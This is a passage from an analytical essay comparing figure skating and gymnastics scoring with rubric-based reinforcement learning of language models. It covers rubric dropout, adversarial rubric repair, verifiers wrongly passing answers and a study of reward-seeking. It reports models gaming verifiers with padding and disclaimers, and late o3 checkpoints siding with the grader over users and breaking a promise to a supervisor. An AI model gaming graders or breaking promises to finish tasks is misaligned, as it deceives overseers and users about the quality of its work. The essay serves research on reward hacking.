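where $w_k$ and $g_k$ are again a criterion's weight and the verifier's verdict, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion stays in and 0 if it is dropped. All 16 answers to a question face the same reduced rubric, since comparing answers marked on different criteria would make no sense. The program draws a new selection at the next step. The verifier still marks every criterion in one call, so the method adds no judging cost.

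Before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout doesn't change which answers earn more on average, but it makes some leads less reliable. Suppose one answer beats its rivals by 4 points because a stock phrase satisfies a single 4-point criterion, and another beats them by 4 points because it does well on four 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points. The first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of only 1. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, but they offer this as intuition and haven't established it.

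They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost at least 20 times as much per token, checked answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. Without dropout, the largest model's score from the stronger judge on hard HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the verifier's score kept rising to 72 per cent. These are the stronger judge's average scores between steps 400 and 600:

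| Model size (parameters) | HealthBench-Hard: no dropout, 30%, 50% | ResearchQA: no dropout, 30%, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2, 29.2, 30.1 | 50.4, 56.8, 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2, 23.9, 26.2 | 41.6, 47.0, 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3, 18.0, 16.3 | 34.4, 36.8, 37.8 |

The largest gains were 3 percentage points on the medical test and 7 on ResearchQA, a test of scientific questions. The medical gain is doubtful, because when Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated the 50 per cent dropout run on the 4-billion-parameter model, it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than the run without dropout. The science result is more convincing, because both dropout rates helped at all three model sizes.

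They recommend dropping 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria. In the medical test of different rates, dropping 50 per cent did best and dropping 60 per cent did worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained to cover what matters. But the scores for all the rates were within 2.4 points of one another, less than the gap between the two repeated runs, so the best rate is uncertain.

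Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. On ResearchQA, the largest model still fell 16.4 points with 50 per cent dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Its peak score was 69.8 with dropout and 67.5 without, so a developer who could detect the peak and stop training there would get much of the benefit without dropout.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same phrase and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5 per cent of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the whole reward for the phrase disappears half the time. It did better than ordinary dropout in all six main comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but did 1.1 points worse in an earlier pair of runs for the 4-billion-parameter medical model.

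A sport could hardly score a random sample of skills, because the draw could decide who wins. Suppose one gymnast performs eight skills worth 0.5 each, for a total of 4.0, and another performs seven worth 0.4 and one worth 1.0, for a total of 3.8. If officials counted only four skills from each routine, drawn at random afterward, the first gymnast would always get 2.0. The second would get 2.2 if the draw included her hardest skill and 1.6 if it didn't, so the gymnast with the lower total would win half the time.

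Such luck evens out over thousands of training steps, but an Olympic final happens only once, and athletes who have trained for years need to know what will count. Coaches can object even to unintended uncertainty, as Fujiki did in complaining that base marks were "still something mysterious". Sports can more easily randomise who judges, since drawing a panel by lot leaves the published rules unchanged.

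### Attacking a rubric before using it

Qin and colleagues showed that one model can find loopholes in another's rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses loopholes found this way to improve the rubric before training. In one example, a question about the capital of France, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks if the rubric checks only the city's name.

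Their method, RubricArmor, repeats these steps for each question:

1. An attacking model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect.
2. A verifier confirms that it gets full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms the defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The verifier checks that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the useful criteria are still there.

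The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. Each criterion must check only one requirement, which avoids the all-or-nothing problem of swimming's base marks.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better answer 77.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics written in a single attempt and 74.0 per cent for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. Writing sample answers without trying to exploit the rubric gave 72.8 per cent, so trying to exploit it seems to help. In reinforcement learning, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 settings.

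The attacks can miss a loophole if the models involved all fail to recognise the same error. In the main experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite filled every role except the verifier, so an error it doesn't recognise could get past both the attacker and the quality judge. Repairs can also be too specific. A criterion about which continent Paris is in won't catch a false claim about its population, and it's impossible to add a criterion for every possible error.

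Sports usually test new rules in real competitions. World Aquatics used its draft factors for artistic swimming at three World Cups before correcting them. Rescoring old routines under a proposed rule would be less disruptive, but it would miss tactics that competitors had no reason to use under the old rules. A sport could instead pay coaches to design the ugliest routine that would score well, then fix the rule before publishing it.

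### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Fairness | Predictability | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared content | One small miss can erase a whole element | Rules are known, but close calls are hard to predict | Cards, video review and appeals |
| Caps | Specialists lose credit for what they do best | High | Low once the limits are set |
| Frequent revision | Favours those who can adapt quickly | Low in sport | New rules and training, or extra model calls at each step |
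| Penalties | May discourage worthwhile risks | High if the faults are clear | Someone must identify and define each fault |
| Random criteria | Luck could decide a single contest | Low for one attempt, better over many | Almost none |
| Testing first | Little cost unless competitors are the testers | High once the rule is final | Many model calls, or trial events |

Caps are probably the easiest remedy for a sport to adopt, because athletes can plan for them and officials can apply them by counting. They work best against repetition and do little for qualities nobody can count. Looking for ways to exploit a draft rule takes more work, but it could prevent mid-season corrections that waste much of athletes' and coaches' preparation.

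Developers can change a model's rubric without notice at every training step, and randomly dropping criteria costs almost nothing. Revising the rubric is more expensive. Shao and colleagues used 27,000 hours of processor time for their final training run and also paid for models to write the criteria and grade answers against them. For a smaller project, it may be a better use of the money to test the rubric once and stop training when an independent judge's scores peak.

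## How far does the comparison between athletes and AI models hold?

The argument from sport to AI has three premises:

1. Athletes and policies both work to raise a score that is only a proxy for quality.
2. Fallible judges mark both.
3. In both cases the rule makers see the results and can revise the rules.

If the comparison holds, how skaters and gymnasts responded to new rules is some evidence of how AI models will respond to similar ones. Most of the comparisons that follow are inferences rather than research findings.

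### Testing the premises

The first premise holds, but it doesn't follow that quality will fall. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which says that if every quality uses up limited resources and a score counts only some of the qualities, maximising the score pushes the others as low as they can go.

Neth's example has two qualities, x and y, and the true value is x + y. Resources are limited, so $2^x + 2^y$ can't exceed 20. Suppose a rubric counts only x. An answer that starts at 3 for each quality has a true value of 6. Maximizing x gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, so the true value falls to 4.25. But an answer that starts at 2 for each rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. An incomplete rubric can therefore hurt a good model more than a poor one. Skating has some protection against this because judges also score composition, so a skater who neglects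 it loses points.

The second premise also holds, though the errors differ. Skating panels change from one event to the next, while a single verifier usually marks every answer in a training run, so a trick that wins an undeserved pass once will probably keep working. Verifiers also tend to err toward passing. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared seven candidate verifiers with their reference panel, all seven wrongly passed more criteria than they wrongly failed, in both medicine and science. This is partly because the untrained model's answers failed most criteria, which left more chances to pass one wrongly. The imbalance still matters, because training starts from such answers and a policy can exploit only the wrong passes.

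The third premise is the weakest. Everyone watching the Pyeongchang Olympics could see that Alina Zagitova had put all her jumps in the second half of her program. But nobody reads all the answers in a training run, and the developer may see only a rising reward. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) recommends scheduled reviews of the behaviour a metric encourages, and such reviews matter more where there are no spectators.

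Gaming may be harder to notice in AI models than in athletes, but it may also be easier to undo. Once developers notice it, they can go back to a copy of the model saved before the gaming began, fix the rubric and train again. When a gymnastics federation devalues a skill, athletes can't get back the years they spent learning it.

### Reading the rules or learning from the reward

A model in training usually isn't shown its rubric, whereas a skater can read the table of values. This difference might seem to prevent gaming. Manheim writes that participants cannot game a metric they don't know.

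Mahmoud and colleagues' results contradict this, at least for AI training, since their policy learned to collect undeserved credit without seeing a rubric. Manheim was writing mainly about people in institutions, who may get a bonus or a grade only occasionally. A policy gets a score for every answer, and each score gives it a little information about the rubric.

Hiding the rubric still helps somewhat. A coach can read a new scoring code and design a routine that nobody has ever performed, while training can only strengthen behavior the policy already shows at least occasionally. Elaborate tricks are therefore less likely in AI, but simple ones, such as adding a disclaimer, can still arise because they need no planning.

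A habit can even spread without earning any points. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not, and $w$ is how strongly training favours that answer. Suppose half of a model's answers have headings. Answers with headings earn an average reward of 0.7 and the rest average 0.5, but only because the model tends to use headings when it knows the subject. If training favours answers in proportion to their reward, the covariance between headings and reward is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.6, so the share of answers with headings rises by 0.05/0.6, from 50 to about 58 per cent.

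Real training algorithms are more complicated, but Soubki and colleagues found that their version of the equation closely tracked how traits spread in models trained with GRPO. A policy can pick up more useless habits than an athlete would, because training has no step like the athlete's asking whether a habit earns points and dropping it if it doesn't.

### Does a model come to aim at the score?

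A policy could collect points through habit alone, or it could learn to work out what its grader rewards and supply that. In the second case, it would be much more like a skater with a table of values. The two cases are hard to tell apart because both lead to high scores.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tried to measure reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite, while the other copy's documents reversed these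 preferences.

The test requires the grader and the users to have opposing preferences. If the documents had said only that the grader liked a certain style, a helpful model might have assumed that users liked it too. Because the preferences conflict, the difference between the two copies shows whether the model follows the grader's preference or the users'.

On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The difference between early and late versions was small when the documents set two of those parties against each other, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever the documents said.

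Højmark and colleagues then tried a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to do the job. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. This is how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
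|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87 per cent was close to the late version's rate before it had read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Its behaviour changed more when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. It then mostly kept its promise, even though the same documents said leadership wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

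This is good evidence that the late version's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader and that this dependence grew during training. It is weaker evidence about models in general, because it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the trend was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. The researchers also had to supply the beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show that a policy works out a hidden rubric by itself.

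It also doesn't show that the model wants a high score for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking includes models that please their grader in order to achieve something else, such as avoiding changes to themselves. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks.

Varied training may encourage this behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that tracking the grader works in many settings. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a simple mathematical model of training, also suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. A skater has only one code to learn, whereas a policy that faces a different hidden rubric for every question would gain more from a general sense of what graders like. If policies acquire this sense, gaming becomes more likely and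 hiding the rubric does less to prevent it.

The same method could show whether rubric training teaches a policy habits or teaches it to pursue a high score. If a policy adds disclaimers out of habit, it should keep adding them after reading that graders dislike them, but it should stop if it adds them to raise its score.

People can also come to aim at a score. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on a long European holiday who turned down the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their fitness trackers. Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where a simplified measure replaces the richer values it was meant to represent. But a person can notice this and take the tracker off. Jason Brown kept skating without quads even though quads earn more points.

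### A million answers against a few programmes

A skater performs a handful of programmes in front of official judges each season. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the policy went through 12,519 questions five times, writing 16 answers to each question every time. This produced about a million marked answers in a day and a half.

This makes gaming more likely, because training can find tricks that are too rare for a person to stumble on. If one answer in 50,000 contains a phrase that fools the verifier, the phrase will appear in about 20 of a million answers. Twenty may still be too few for training to reinforce the phrase reliably, which may be why the model in Wang and colleagues' experiments missed some of the bonuses.

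The million attempts are also divided among many questions, each with its own rubric. The policy gets only 80 chances to find a loophole in a single rubric, but a million to find a trick that works on most of them. We would therefore expect policies to learn general tricks, such as longer answers and standard disclaimers, and this is largely what Mahmoud and colleagues found. Athletes can more easily exploit a quirk in one rule, because they can read it and discuss it with a coach.

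### Bodies, reputations and rivals

Athletes' bodies limit which skills they can learn, and a failed attempt can injure them. A language model can add another paragraph with very little extra computation, and it can produce bad answers during training without risk of injury. Both differences make language models more likely than athletes to game a scoring rubric.

Developers set artificial limits instead. Mahmoud and colleagues capped answers at 2,000 tokens (word fragments) and included a small penalty for drifting from the original model's way of writing. With the weak verifier, medical answers still grew to about four times their original length.

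Athletes also care about their reputation and about the sport itself. Hurka (2015) notes in *On Judged Sports* that some football teams refuse to play defensively because it is ugly, even though it would help them win. A verifier normally marks each answer without knowing the model's earlier ones, so a trick that fails once does not give the model a bad reputation. Any restraint has to come from the model's earlier training or from the reward.

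The difference in ranking matters less than it first seems. A skater needs only to beat her rivals, so a leader can stop trying for more points. Hurka gives the example of Brian Orser, who led Brian Boitano going into the free skate at the 1988 Olympics. Orser replaced his second triple Axel with a double because he thought it would be enough, and he finished second. A model trained on a rubric has no rivals to beat, so training keeps pushing its score up until it reaches the maximum or the developer stops, which makes gaming more likely.

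But under GRPO, answers do compete in a sense, because each is compared with others to the same question. Suppose 16 answers are equally good and a trick adds 0.2 to the reward. If one answer uses it, that answer scores 0.19 above the group's average, before any rescaling. If 15 use it, each scores only 0.01 above average, and the one without it scores 0.19 below. Once every answer uses the trick, it gives no advantage, but an answer that drops it falls below average. Skaters were in the same position when all their rivals had level 4 spins.

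### Who decides what counts as good?

A quadruple jump scores more than a triple partly because skating is a contest in doing difficult things. A medical answer, by contrast, is meant to help a patient, who needs the right dose whether or not anyone has written a rubric.

Philosophers disagree about how far rules define excellence in judged sports. Bernard Suits defined a game as an activity whose rules forbid the most efficient means to a goal, as golf forbids carrying the ball to the hole. He eventually decided that diving and figure skating were performances, like a piano competition, rather than games. Scott Kretchmar replied that the goal of diving is just to get into the water, and that the demand for beauty is one of the obstacles the rules create.

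Hurka thinks the reverse, that the goal is a beautiful dive or skate and the required somersaults and jumps are the obstacles. His best evidence is that skaters cared about beauty from the start and the harder jumps came later. On this view, difficulty is still part of the achievement, but beauty is a standard older than the scoring rules, and people can fairly complain when the rules don't reward it.

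If Hurka is right, the contrast between athletes and AI models is one of degree. Skaters can defend quads as a real achievement, but a padded answer can't be defended that way, because nobody wants extra obstacles between a patient and the right dose. This difference doesn't make a policy more likely to chase points, but it means more of the point-chasing counts as gaming.

### The case against learning from sport

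A sceptic could reasonably ignore sport altogether. The famous examples are the striking ones, and journalists seldom report on a rule change that athletes ignored. Sport also has no control group. The ISU changed several rules at once in 2018, so it is hard to tell what each change did, and Liu and Shen face the same problem in explaining the fall in national bias. AI researchers can train two copies of a model that differ in one respect and compare them, so evidence from skaters seems unnecessary.

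Sport has decades of public marks under changing rules, and not all of the evidence is anecdotal. Liu and Shen used data on over 23,000 performances, and the random starting order in gymnastics finals is close to an experiment. Athletes and coaches also had years to adapt to each code, and officials then had to respond. Most of the AI experiments cover one short training run, often with a small model and a rubric that never changes.

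That reply works only for some questions. Developers can't learn from sport how often a particular verifier will make mistakes, or how many training steps a policy needs to find them. When an experiment contradicts an expectation based on human behavior, as happened with the idea that a secret metric is safe, developers should trust the experiment. Sport is more useful for suggesting what to test, and for studying what happens after rule makers close one loophole and competitors have time to find the next.

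Researchers could also avoid the problem of selected examples by studying every change in the ISU's tables over ten years. For each change, they could predict from the points alone which elements skaters would add or drop, then check the predictions against the published score sheets. Counting the wrong predictions as well as the right ones would show how reliably skaters follow the points.
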